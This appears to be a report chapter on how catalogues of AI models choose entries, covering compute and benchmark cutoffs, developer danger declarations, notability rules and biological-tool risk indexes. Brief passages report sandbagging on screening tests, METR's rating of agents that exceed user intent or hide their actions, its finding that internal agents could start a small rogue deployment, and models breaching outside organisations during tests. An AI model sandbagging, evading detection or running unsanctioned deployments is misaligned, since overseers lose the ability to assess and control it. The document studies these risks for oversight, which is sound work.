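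A threshold on this index can also be fixed or moving. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the top model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 167, and the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A fixed cutoff of 150 would include GPT-5 and everything better. A moving cutoff 14 points below the highest score would now be 153, which excludes GPT-5. It would generally include models at least as good as the leader of a year earlier. Unlike a top-ten rule, it would not limit the number of models included.

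The index has drawbacks as a rule for admission. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results arrive, so a model can cross a fixed threshold without changing. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of the data and 142.7 in a later one, so a cutoff of 142.5 would exclude it at first and later include it. Compilers could deal with this by keeping any model that has ever qualified. A harder problem is that a combined score measures general ability. A model with a mediocre average could be excellent at finding security flaws, and specialised models may have no score.

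### Danger levels that developers declare

Developers also publish judgments about specific dangers. Before release, many test their models against safety frameworks, which state in advance what abilities would require stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In the April 2025 version, a model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

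OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began rolling the model out two days later. A catalogue that included models based on such declarations could have listed Astra before the public had access, when no outsider could have calculated a reliable score. The declaration also concerns a specific danger, which neither training compute nor the ECI measures.

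A developer may assign a model a capability level as a precaution, without finding that the model has reached it. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. A catalogue should therefore distinguish between "reached", "not ruled out" and "treated as a precaution".

When a company declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the catalogue entry should also name the framework that sets the threshold, since companies set their own. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that have no framework, or that test too little to notice when a model crosses a threshold, will not make such declarations. If a catalogue relied on declarations alone, its list of dangerous models would over-represent the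 developers that test most thoroughly. Declarations work better as an additional criterion, for models that other criteria might miss or identify too late.

### Screening models before full tests

All capability rules are partly circular. Compilers can't tell whether a model qualifies until someone has tested it, but thorough tests are expensive, so evaluators usually choose models they already think are important. A capable model from an obscure developer may therefore have no results and fail to qualify, which makes it look the same in the data as a weak model. Its absence from the catalogue then gives evaluators one less reason to test it.

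Developers face a similar problem with their own models and deal with it in stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some set a compute threshold below which models don't need to be assessed for severe risks, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Models that developers expect to score well below the frontier on general benchmarks usually don't need these assessments either. For the rest, developers start with a stage that takes days, in which they run mostly automated benchmarks and compare the results with those of models they have already assessed.

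If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for particular skills that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For models near a threshold of concern, this stage takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The most demanding stage simulates much of an attack, for example by having novices attempt the steps with and without the model's help.

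Compilers could use the same approach. Suppose they have 200 candidates, and each model takes two working days to screen and two weeks to assess fully. Fully assessing all 200 would take 400 weeks of work, while screening them all and fully assessing the 30 that look most capable would take 140. The compute threshold for the screen can be low, because screening a weak model takes only two days. The Forum notes that developers, too, may deliberately send more models on for further testing than they need to.

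A capable model may score low on the screen because it refused to answer, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Some models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Compilers should look for these causes before rejecting a model, and fully assess a small random sample of the models they reject. If they checked 10 of 170 rejected models and none qualified, up to about a quarter of the rejected models could still qualify, at the usual 95% confidence level. Checking more models would narrow this range, but each full assessment takes two weeks.

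Screening results also go out of date. The Forum points out that users often find better ways to get results from a model in the months after its release, so the model may later show abilities that were out of reach at launch. The catalogue's maintainers should therefore keep a dated record of each rejected model and screen it again when better tools become available.

### Models below the EU threshold and the official list

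Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP but its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

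The criteria for designation go beyond test performance. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, mentions the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A distilled model with millions of users could therefore qualify even if it took little compute to train. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait at least another six months before asking again.

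An official list would save compilers much of this work. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Its August announcement about enforcement describes the new complaint and whistleblower tools but does not mention a list.

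On 29 August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, including questions about safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission has not named the companies, although a senior commissioner reportedly confirmed that some of them develop the world's most advanced models. Until an official list appears, compilers can use a label such as "estimated above 10^25 FLOP" and leave a separate field for the Commission's classification. Once it does, they can check which models the list includes below the threshold and which it omits above it.

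## Selecting models by use, influence or developer

A model can matter because millions of people use it, because other researchers built on it or because of the company that developed it. Training compute and test scores don't measure any of this, so some catalogue compilers also use other criteria. Epoch AI applies them to models, the AI Agent Index to products and the Future of Life Institute to companies. Most of these criteria measure general importance rather than danger, so a catalogue based on them can include models that aren't dangerous and miss some that are.

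### Epoch AI's notability rule

A model needs reliable documentation and a component that learns from data to enter Epoch AI's database. Its developers must also have trained it, so a purely theoretical design doesn't qualify. Epoch AI marks some entries as notable, and its *Downloads* recommends this subset for data analysis. For 1,128 models, or 30% of the database, Epoch AI has recorded at least one reason for considering the model notable.

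As of June 2026, a model was notable if it met any one of six conditions:

- over 5,000 citations
- a high training cost
- over one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance
- historical significance equivalent to the conditions above
- notability at least as great as under the other conditions, in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

The citation figure comes from the page that sets out the rule. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a general introduction to the data, still gives an older cutoff of 1,000 citations.

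To meet the cost condition, a model's training must have cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. The $1 million minimum applies until the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, after which the cutoff rises with that model's cost. If a developer spends $500 million on a model, for example, the cutoff rises to $5 million, and a new $3 million model no longer qualifies.

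Epoch AI doesn't specify whether its cost test compares a model with the most expensive one at the time of the model's release or at the time of the check. Llama 2-70B cost an estimated $1.1 million to train, and its record lists training cost as one of four grounds for notability. It would fail the cost test if compilers compared it with a $500 million model released years later. Llama 2 would still be notable because it has almost 17,000 citations, but a model that qualified only on cost would drop out. Compilers who borrow this test should use the most expensive model at the time of release, so that an entry doesn't lose its status because another company later spent more.

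Epoch AI considers a model state of the art if there is good reason to believe it was the best in existence at "a task of genuine interest". The usual evidence is a top result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, has ten submissions from at least three research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. These thresholds are fairly low, so specialised models can qualify in fields where few people work.

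Epoch AI illustrates the rule with two papers. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, about a system that learned to play video games, qualifies because it has over 5,000 citations and the system advanced the state of the art. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* also reports on trained models, but it meets none of the conditions because the models were small, the paper isn't highly cited and its purpose was to study scaling rather than set records.

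Epoch AI accepts the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, for its historical significance. The system has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed. *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*, a theoretical work on similar systems, is also historically significant, but Epoch AI rejects it because nobody trained a model for it.

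### The AI Agent Index's ten tests

The AI Agent Index has a stricter rule. According to its *Further Details* page, a product must pass all four tests of agency, at least one of three tests of impact and all three tests of practicality. The table shows what each test requires and how Claude Code, an Anthropic product in the index, meets it.

| Group | Test | Requirement | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
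| Agency: all four | Autonomy | Can do most of a task alone, with the user making critical decisions | Can take several steps without approval |
| | Goal complexity | Can pursue a broad goal and make at least three tool calls unaided | Plans its work and keeps a to-do list |
| | Environmental interaction | Can choose tools and change things on a computer | Edits files and runs commands |
| | Generality | Can handle vague instructions and new tasks | Asks for clarification when it needs it and adapts to different tasks |
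| Impact: at least one | Public interest | 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project | 348,625 searches in its peak month |
| | Market significance | Developer worth at least $1 billion | Anthropic valued at $183 billion |
| | Developer significance | Developer belongs to at least one of four named groups | Anthropic belongs to three |
| Practicality: all three | Public availability | The public can use it | On general release since May 2025 |
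| | Deployability | Works with little setup and no software engineering expertise | Ready to use with a subscription |
| | General purpose | Can do tasks in many fields | Sold for coding, but can do other work through code |

GitHub is a site where developers share code, and users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The four groups in the developer test are the companies in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories of an international voluntary safety pledge, and the signatories of a Chinese one.

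GitHub Copilot's agent fails the last test because Staufer and colleagues class it as a tool for coding only. It easily passes the impact tests, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which is worth far more than $1 billion. But to be included, a product must also pass every practicality test, however many users it has.

The difference between Claude Code and Copilot is less clear-cut than it appears in the table, since both companies sell their products to programmers. Staufer and colleagues judge a product by what it can do in practice, regardless of how its developer advertises it. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise avoid scrutiny by describing a general agent as a coding tool. But the rule sets no threshold for how much a coding tool must do besides coding, so someone has to decide that.

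By contrast, any product from a large company can easily pass the impact tests. Two of the three concern the developer, so an experiment that Google released yesterday would pass even with no users. The same agent from a start-up worth $20 million that belonged to none of the groups would need 10,000 searches or, for an open-source project, 20,000 stars.

### Choosing companies for the AI Safety Index

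For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute starts with companies that have released the most capable models currently available. It also considers companies that did so in the past and are still investing in frontier systems. It sets no numerical cutoff. Arena supplied historical rankings as well as the April one, so the institute could check how long each company had stayed near the top. The selection therefore depends less on when it is made, since a company doesn't lose its place just because a competitor has recently released a better model.

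The institute also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose five American companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one French company (Mistral). It plans to cover more regions later.

The Future of Life Institute specifies which condition a company met only for DeepSeek, so readers can't tell whether Mistral qualified through its models or because the index needed a European company. The three companies with failing grades come from the US, China and Europe, which the institute takes as evidence that inadequate safety is a global problem. However, Europe may be represented only because of the regional rule, and one company is too few to judge a continent. The grades show that a company in any of the three regions can fail, but not which region has the safest developers.

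### What use, citations and valuation reveal about risk

The number of users is the most informative of these measures because it indicates how many people a failure could affect. Suppose a fault in a chatbot leads it to give dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each month. The fault would affect about ten people a month if the chatbot had a million users, which is Epoch AI's cutoff, and about 1,000 if it had 100 million. A catalogue for analysing such faults should therefore include the most popular models even if they are no longer the most capable.

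The number of users is a much poorer guide to the risk from deliberate misuse, because one person with the right tool can cause great harm. It is also hard to establish for models with open weights, since the developer can't count the people who run copies on their own computers.

Staufer and colleagues use search volume as a substitute for user numbers. They had a language model generate search terms for each product and told it to avoid ambiguous names. "Comet", for example, is a browser from the AI company Perplexity, but most people who search for the word could be looking for information about astronomy, so the team would use a term such as "perplexity comet browser". Some products remain hard to measure because they are part of a larger one and people rarely search for them by name. People also search for products out of curiosity, so a product with a widely reported security flaw could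 pass the test because of the flaw. Including it may be useful in a catalogue for risk analysis, but its search volume wouldn't mean many people use it.

Citations measure influence among researchers. They can show which methods are spreading, and a method that thousands of papers build on may eventually appear in dangerous models. But citations are only loosely related to risk. The video game system in Epoch AI's example has thousands of citations and poses no obvious threat.

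Citations also accumulate slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, the counts for most papers update automatically at the start of each month, and staff add older models when they newly identify them as notable. A model can therefore pass 5,000 citations years after its release, when hardly anyone uses it. Someone who relied on citations to find models for testing would find many of them too late. Models released without a paper may never qualify this way, and the database has a citation count for only 40% of its entries.

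A high valuation means investors expect a company to make a lot of money. Such a company can often get a new product to many customers quickly, so valuation partly indicates future reach. However, selecting by valuation favours established firms, and valuation doesn't measure what a product can do. If two companies release equally capable agents, the smaller company's agent may even be riskier, because that company may have fewer people to test it.

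Selecting by membership of the named groups can bias what a catalogue shows about safety practices. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to develop safety frameworks, so including products because their developers signed makes such frameworks look more common. Staufer and colleagues found that 15 of their 30 agents refer to one, but the share among all agents is probably lower. This test alone may have little effect, since many signatories are also worth over $1 billion and would have qualified anyway. But large companies may be more likely to publish frameworks, so selecting by company value could cause the same bias.

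### The biases that the index's compilers concede

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that their criteria for significance favour well-funded companies and established products, and may disadvantage new developers and regional innovations. Measures of public interest favour consumer products, because people search less often for software that their employer provides. The index also leaves out agents made for a single field, such as law, and those that companies use only internally. Smaller products may pose new risks or disclose more or less about safety than those in the index.

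One of their remedies was to use search terms in more than one language. This helps directly, because a product that people look up mainly in Chinese would otherwise seem less popular than it is. The expert advice on Chinese products and the comparisons with other lists can only add candidates, so a small developer's agent found in this way still has to pass one of the same three impact tests.

The rule corrects one of the biases by requiring a product to pass only one impact test. Business software with few searches can therefore qualify through its developer's valuation, and 13 of the 30 agents in the index are for businesses. This works because the companies that make such software are often large. It does not help a small company that sells to other businesses, which is likely to have few searches, a low valuation and no membership of the named groups.

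Compilers who are worried about small developers could add an impact test that doesn't depend on fame or money, such as admitting any agent that works without supervision for more than a day. Alternatively, they could reserve five of 30 places for products that pass every test except those for impact. The reserved places would take up a sixth of the research time, but they would let the compilers check whether small developers differ from large ones, which isn't possible with the 2025 index.

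### Fixed rules and discretion

A fixed rule lets two people with the same data select the same models. Users can apply the rule themselves, and a developer that objects to being included in the catalogue can see exactly why it was. But compilers can't foresee every important model, so Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute both allow exceptions to their rules.

Epoch AI's example is a model on the frontier of cost-efficiency, meaning no other model does the same task better for the same price or less. Suppose the best model on a test scores 90% at $50 per task and a new one scores 85% at $1. The new model would meet none of the five other conditions. It isn't state of the art, may have been cheap to train, and is too recent to have many users or citations. Yet it could matter more for risk than the best one, because far more people can afford to use it on a large scale.

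Staff also use judgment when applying the other conditions. GraphCast, a weather model, had no result on a recognised benchmark, but Epoch AI found its comparison with other weather models convincing, even though the database used isn't a standalone benchmark. Historical significance requires even more judgment. Many early neural networks performed worse than other methods of their time, so a performance test would have excluded the ancestors of today's models.

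Discretion can bias a catalogue because people make exceptions only for models they know about and find interesting. If Epoch AI's staff follow language models more closely than audio models, they will probably notice more cheap, capable language models. The number of exceptions can also rise because the team has grown or become more willing to make them, which would look like a change in AI to anyone counting notable models per year.

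Recording the reasons for each exception makes these problems easier to detect. The published field for notability in Epoch AI's database has five possible values, one for each condition except staff discretion, so users can't select the discretionary entries or remove them from an analysis. DataHub, a site that hosts a copy of the data, also lists a column called "Notability criteria notes", but free text is hard to filter reliably. Adding a sixth value, "staff discretion", would let users filter these entries and would take almost no work.

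The Future of Life Institute documents its exception for DeepSeek better, because it gives a reason (continued investment in research towards superintelligence) and a time limit. Readers who disagree with the exception can recalculate without DeepSeek, which lowers the share of companies with a failing grade from three of nine (33%) to two of eight (25%).

Compilers should record reasons for rejections too. Staufer and colleagues published their list of candidates without the reason for each rejection. The coding tool Cursor, for example, is on the list but not among the AI Agent Index's 30 products. It may have failed for the same reason as Copilot, but readers have to guess. The team does publish search volumes for both admitted and rejected products, so readers can see which ones passed that test. Naming the failed test for each of the 65 rejected products would take only a few words per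 product.

Fixed rules also need a record, because compilers can change them. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* had no entry about the notability cutoffs, so it doesn't explain why Epoch AI's pages give both 1,000 and 5,000 citations. A dated list of rules and exceptions would also show when an exception should become a rule. If staff admit five cheap models in a year for the same reason, they could set a cutoff for cost-efficiency and apply it to every model in the database, including those they had overlooked.

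## Selecting models for their safety relevance

A model is relevant to safety if it could cause serious harm or if it shows something important about how AI systems go wrong. Safety relevance can be a reason to list a model whatever its age, size or general capability. Biological models are an example of why compilers need this as a separate criterion. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), Epoch AI puts their training compute, where estimates exist, between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a catalogue that used the same threshold would leave out all of these models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines whether the EU's rules should cover one family of protein models anyway.

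"Dangerous" is too vague to be an inclusion criterion, because two compilers with the same evidence could easily disagree about a model. A usable criterion has to be based on a fact that someone else can check, such as a specific hazardous capability, weak or absent safeguards, involvement in a documented incident, or being the first or clearest case of a risky behaviour.

### Testing for a hazardous capability

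Biological weapons are much older than AI, so a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed the extra capability that AI-enabled tools give people. This approach makes safety relevance easier to test, because an evaluator can measure the extra capability by comparing people who use a model with people who have only the internet or older software.

How much a language model helps novices depends on the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, however, access to models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. A model could therefore meet a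 criterion based on computer work but not one based on laboratory work. The criterion should specify the task, the kind of user and the alternative with which the model is compared. Chan and colleagues recommend separate results for each group of users, because beginners and specialists gain different things from the same model.

Compilers must also decide how capable a model has to be for inclusion. Chan and colleagues distinguish between designing a working protein, designing a whole genome and producing a hazardous organism, and they point out that novelty alone doesn't make a sequence dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly focuses on tools that materially contribute to work such as biological design and engineering, and gives less attention to tools for harmless classification or quality control.

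### Safeguards, incidents and first cases

A lack of safeguards is by itself a poor reason to list a biology model because almost none of these models has any. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of the frontier language models in its database but for only 1.4% of the other models. A rule that admitted every model without safeguards would admit nearly the whole field, including harmless tools. A more useful rule would admit models that can do a named hazardous task and have no documented safeguards.

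Compilers can make "weak" more precise by recording separate facts about access. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, for example, has fields for whether users have to pay, whether the provider verifies their identity and whether they can download the weights. But a documented safeguard doesn't show that a model is safe. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later trained the model further and gave it a modest ability in the area the developers had tried to exclude.

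The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, describes a collection of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. METR rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended and on what it did to avoid detection. A catalogue could admit every model involved in an incident above a stated level on either scale. Some of the incidents come from developers' public reports and others from private disclosures or METR's own tests. A developer that reports its incidents honestly could therefore have more models in such a catalogue than one that hides them, so the number of entries per company would be a bad measure of safety.

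A model can also deserve an entry because it was the first or clearest example of a risk. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to propose tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours. Even if nobody uses that model again, it is a clear example of how a beneficial tool can become harmful. Compilers can check the literature to see whether a model was the first. Deciding whether it is the clearest example takes more judgment, so they should name the behaviour and the other cases they considered.

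| Ground for inclusion | Possible rule | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous capability | Users do significantly better at a named harmful task with the model than without it | The Global Risk Index scores tools on capabilities relevant to misuse |
| Weak or absent safeguards | No documented safeguards, combined with a hazardous capability | Epoch AI records safeguards but doesn't select by them |
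| Documented incident | A developer, evaluator or affected organisation has identified the model in an incident report | METR collects incidents; using them to select models is a proposal |
| First or clearest case | No earlier model showed the named behaviour, or none showed it as clearly | A proposal; the nearest existing rule is Epoch AI's condition of historical significance |

A developer's declaration that a model has reached a dangerous level can support the first of these grounds, but most developers of biological tools have no framework for making one.

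### How the Global Risk Index chose 57 tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. The researchers began with eight categories:

- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
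- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation.

Zakaria counts 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from a literature search, 196 from asking experts and 45 from a targeted search. A compiler who relied on papers alone could have missed the more than a fifth that came from outside the literature search. Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107 and don't explain the difference, but at about 2% it is too small to affect the conclusions.

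The researchers then shortlisted 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities. From these they chose a "minimal set" of 57, balancing the variety of tasks within each category, the types of tool and the capabilities relevant to misuse. This makes sense for a first survey, because a varied set covers more of the field than the same number of similar protein design tools would.

The 57 tools assessed aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because the researchers had little reason to assess two tools with much the same abilities. The 310 they shortlisted but didn't assess could include some that are just as worrying. Anyone who wants to find every dangerous tool should look for others like each one rated Red. The researchers also looked for frontier capabilities before they assessed misuse, so a tool that newer ones had overtaken could have dropped out even if it was still useful to someone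 planning harm.

For each of the 57 tools, the researchers recorded where and when it appeared and mapped it to the steps on a path to misuse. They scored its misuse-relevant capabilities and its maturity and availability, then combined these scores into one. They recommended action on the 13 tools rated Red, advised considering action on the 15 rated Amber, and saw no need for immediate action on the other 29. Zakaria presents the results as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, so a Red rating is a reason to test a tool and doesn't prove that it would help an attacker.

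### What a Red rating combines

Because the composite score includes availability, it can change even when a tool's abilities haven't. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, its tool for designing proteins, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a company published the weights of a restricted tool like this, the tool would become easier to misuse and its composite score should rise. An analyst estimating how much harm someone could do with stolen weights needs the capability score on its own.

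The composite score also makes it harder to interpret the finding that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source. If openness raises a tool's score, open tools will be common in the Red group even if they are no more capable than restricted ones. Chan and colleagues report a more informative result from the Index's researchers, who found no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility. Developers apparently don't restrict the more dangerous tools more tightly than the others. With only 57 tools, however, the researchers could have missed a weak relationship.

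The Red share of 23% (13 of 57 tools) also cannot be applied to the whole field, because the researchers deliberately chose the 57 from the most advanced tools instead of sampling at random. Applying it to all 1,131 tools would give about 260 Red tools, but the actual share could be much lower.

RAND plans to use its Risk Index Observatory to assess new tools as they appear. A language model specialised in biology will first screen the tools' technical descriptions, and experts will then review the tools that seem most important. This should be much faster than repeating the whole study, but the screening could miss a tool whose developers don't mention its hazardous uses. The experts should therefore also check some of the rejected tools.

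RAND is also developing a calculator that will let developers of these tools enter a model's characteristics and release plans and receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate. The calculator could still be useful because developers can run it before publishing the weights, whereas outside assessments usually come afterwards.

### Epoch AI's biology datasets

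Epoch AI collects biology models without first judging whether they are dangerous. It has two datasets with different inclusion rules. One, which held 383 models on 25 May 2026, includes only models trained directly and explicitly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, protein structures or measurements of cells. Epoch AI compiled this dataset mainly from a literature review and expects that some important models are missing.

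A rule that selects models by their training data is easy to apply because most papers describe the data. But it includes many harmless models and can exclude general-purpose chatbots, which may have learned a lot about biology from ordinary text. Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. A catalogue for biological risk should include chatbots that score this well, although a good score on written questions doesn't show that a model can guide someone through a whole experiment.

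The other dataset avoids this problem by including frontier language models. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, in nine categories that Epoch AI adapted from the Global Risk Index. Epoch AI merged the two pathogen categories and added general-purpose models, research agents that can use biological tools, and agents that help with ideas and planning.

Epoch AI's staff searched three academic databases, partly with keywords from the Index's researchers, and found about 34,000 candidate papers. A language model labelled each paper "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" based on its title and abstract. The staff kept the "Maybe" papers because missing a relevant paper would be worse than screening an extra one. A language model then screened the full texts, and another extracted facts about each model. The software couldn't retrieve 643 papers. Staff downloaded 478 of these by hand and excluded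 the remaining 165, which they would have had to buy individually.

For 1,124 of the 1,196 models, the annotation comes from AI alone. The staff reviewed the other 72 in full because they considered them notable. A biology model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- a noteworthy person or group created it
- its GitHub repository has more than 1,000 stars
- its paper has over 100 citations
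- *Nature* or *Science* published it
- Epoch AI's staff consider it notable for another reason.

None of these conditions measures danger, so an obscure tool with a serious hazardous capability would get only the automated annotation, while a famous and harmless one would get a manual review. Reserving some of the manual reviews for models in the most sensitive categories, such as pathogen property prediction, would be better for risk analysis.

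Epoch AI's staff also checked by hand every entry for which the software reported safeguards. This catches safeguards that the software wrongly reported but not those it overlooked, so the resulting figure, 3.2% of all models, could be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found safeguards for a similar share of biological tools, 3% of 375, which makes a large error less likely. Checking 100 of the entries without reported safeguards would give a direct estimate of how many the software misses.

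The table shows which questions the Index and the larger Epoch AI dataset can answer.

| Question | Global Risk Index | Epoch AI's 1,196 models |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools most need testing? | Yes, among the 57, for people who have the names | No |
| How common are safeguards? | No, because the 57 aren't a representative sample | Approximately, for documented models since September 2024 |
| Are the more dangerous tools harder to get? | Yes, but only among the 57 | No, because it has no danger scores |
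| Which models do others build on? | Not a question it was designed for | Yes; 58 of the 253 models adapted from another one use the ESM-2 family |
| Can outsiders check the selection? | No, because the names are secret | Yes, because the names are public |

If RAND scored a random sample of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue, it could estimate what share of the field is dangerous, which is not currently possible with either catalogue alone. Given the figures for ESM-2, assessors could also choose tools by how widely other models use them, since a hazardous ability in one widely used model could pass to dozens of others.

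### Models the public cannot use

Some of the most safety-relevant models are available only to their developers' staff. In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR non-public information, including how they used the models. METR's *Progress Report* identifies the models only by company.

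METR concluded that AI agents inside these four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't hide a significant one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. These conclusions concern the companies' agents in general, so a compiler shouldn't copy them into four entries as if METR had reached the same finding about each model.

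A catalogue can still list a model that has no public name. An entry might read "Meta's most capable internal model, early 2026", with METR as the source and most other fields marked "not public". If the company later releases a model, the compiler should merge the two entries only with good evidence that they describe the same model. Otherwise, the compiler can note that they may be the same, so that readers don't count both.

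METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment than the current practice of assessing a single model at its public release. This is a good argument for including company entries in a catalogue about internal use. The software that monitors a company's agents may also cover several models, and a company can replace its best internal model between editions of the catalogue. Model entries are still necessary for incidents because analysts need to know which systems were involved.

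A catalogue limited to publicly released models would exclude internal models even if they had already affected outside organisations. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three such organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. If the catalogue also admitted models involved in incidents, this disclosure would be enough to include all three.

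Such entries depend on what companies choose to reveal, and METR's report covers only four developers. Compilers should therefore also list the companies for which they have no information about internal models.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar risks

Critics can fairly object that experts disagree about which models are dangerous, so two competent teams could produce different lists. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of the subject were at an early stage and often speculative, and that the evidence didn't show an immediate risk from the models of the time. Those models are now old, and the later study of computer-based tasks found a large effect, but the laboratory trial did not. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* describes a continuing dispute over whether biological tools add to real-world danger.

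Compilers can measure this disagreement by having two experts rate the same tools independently. Suppose each rates 13 of 57 tools Red. If they chose at random, their choices would overlap on about three tools. An overlap of 11 would show that they applied much the same standard, while an overlap of five would suggest that the rule needs clearer definitions. Strong agreement shows that the list doesn't depend mainly on who did the rating, but it doesn't prove that the experts are right, since both may share a mistaken assumption. Compilers of notable models also rely on judgment and could use the same check.

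The criterion also favours risks that people already know how to test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) evaluated biological risks but left out biological foundation models and autonomous biological research because there were no standard benchmarks for them, although it says these capabilities could give attackers a qualitatively different level of help. A catalogue that admitted only models with a bad test result would therefore omit some of the models analysts know least about.

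Combining models and tools can also create risks. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss dangers at their boundaries, and that the risk from a biological tool changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose model or builds it into an agent. A language model that plans experiments and a tool that designs proteins might each receive a low score, even though an agent that uses both could do much more than either alone. Such a combination may need its own entry, like other systems built around a model.

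No rule can account for every unknown risk, but compilers can make such risks easier to find. If the Index's researchers assessed 57 tools again, they could choose 50 by the existing method and draw seven at random from the rest of the shortlist. A Red rating among those seven would show that the existing method misses tools relevant to safety. Open-ended tests, such as the eight broad challenges METR gave agents alongside its benchmarks, can also reveal behaviour that no benchmark was designed to measure.

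### The cost of a secret list

Most of the tools identified for the Index appear in published papers, so their names are already public, but a ranking would save an attacker from having to compare more than a thousand of them. The benefit of publicity depends on who controls access to a tool. If a developer runs the tool on its own servers, criticism may persuade it to add safeguards. Developers can't take back copies of the eight Red tools that are fully open source, so publicizing those tools has less benefit to weigh against the risk.

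Publishers differ in how much they disclose about the models they catalogue. The Global Risk Index doesn't name its 57 tools. Epoch AI names all 1,196 models but withholds the information about safeguards, which researchers and others with a legitimate interest can request. This probably conceals little about specialised models, since about 99% of them have no safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, names new tools such as RFdiffusion3 in its regular survey of the field, the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026).

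Withholding the names prevents outsiders from pointing out a missing tool, disputing a rating or seeing whether a Red tool has since become easier to get. Manlangit and colleagues lacked the Index's list when they studied how US and British rules apply to protein engineering tools, the category with the most tools on which the Index recommends action. They instead used 361 models from an Epoch AI dataset and could assign only 103 to a country, including 42 to the US and 11 to the UK.

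Their substitute also lacked three influential models. It excluded ESM-2 and ESM-3 because Epoch AI classes them as general-purpose, and it didn't contain ProteinMPNN. People outside the Index's team can't tell whether these models are among the 57, so they can't judge how well the substitute matches the original. Manlangit and colleagues nonetheless support keeping the names secret, and they withheld their own data that link tools to risks.

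RAND intends to publish summaries from the Risk Index Observatory and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government audiences. Governments need the details most, but they may have little reason to publish corrections, and academics could not check the ratings. Epoch AI's policy of considering researchers' requests is better in this respect.

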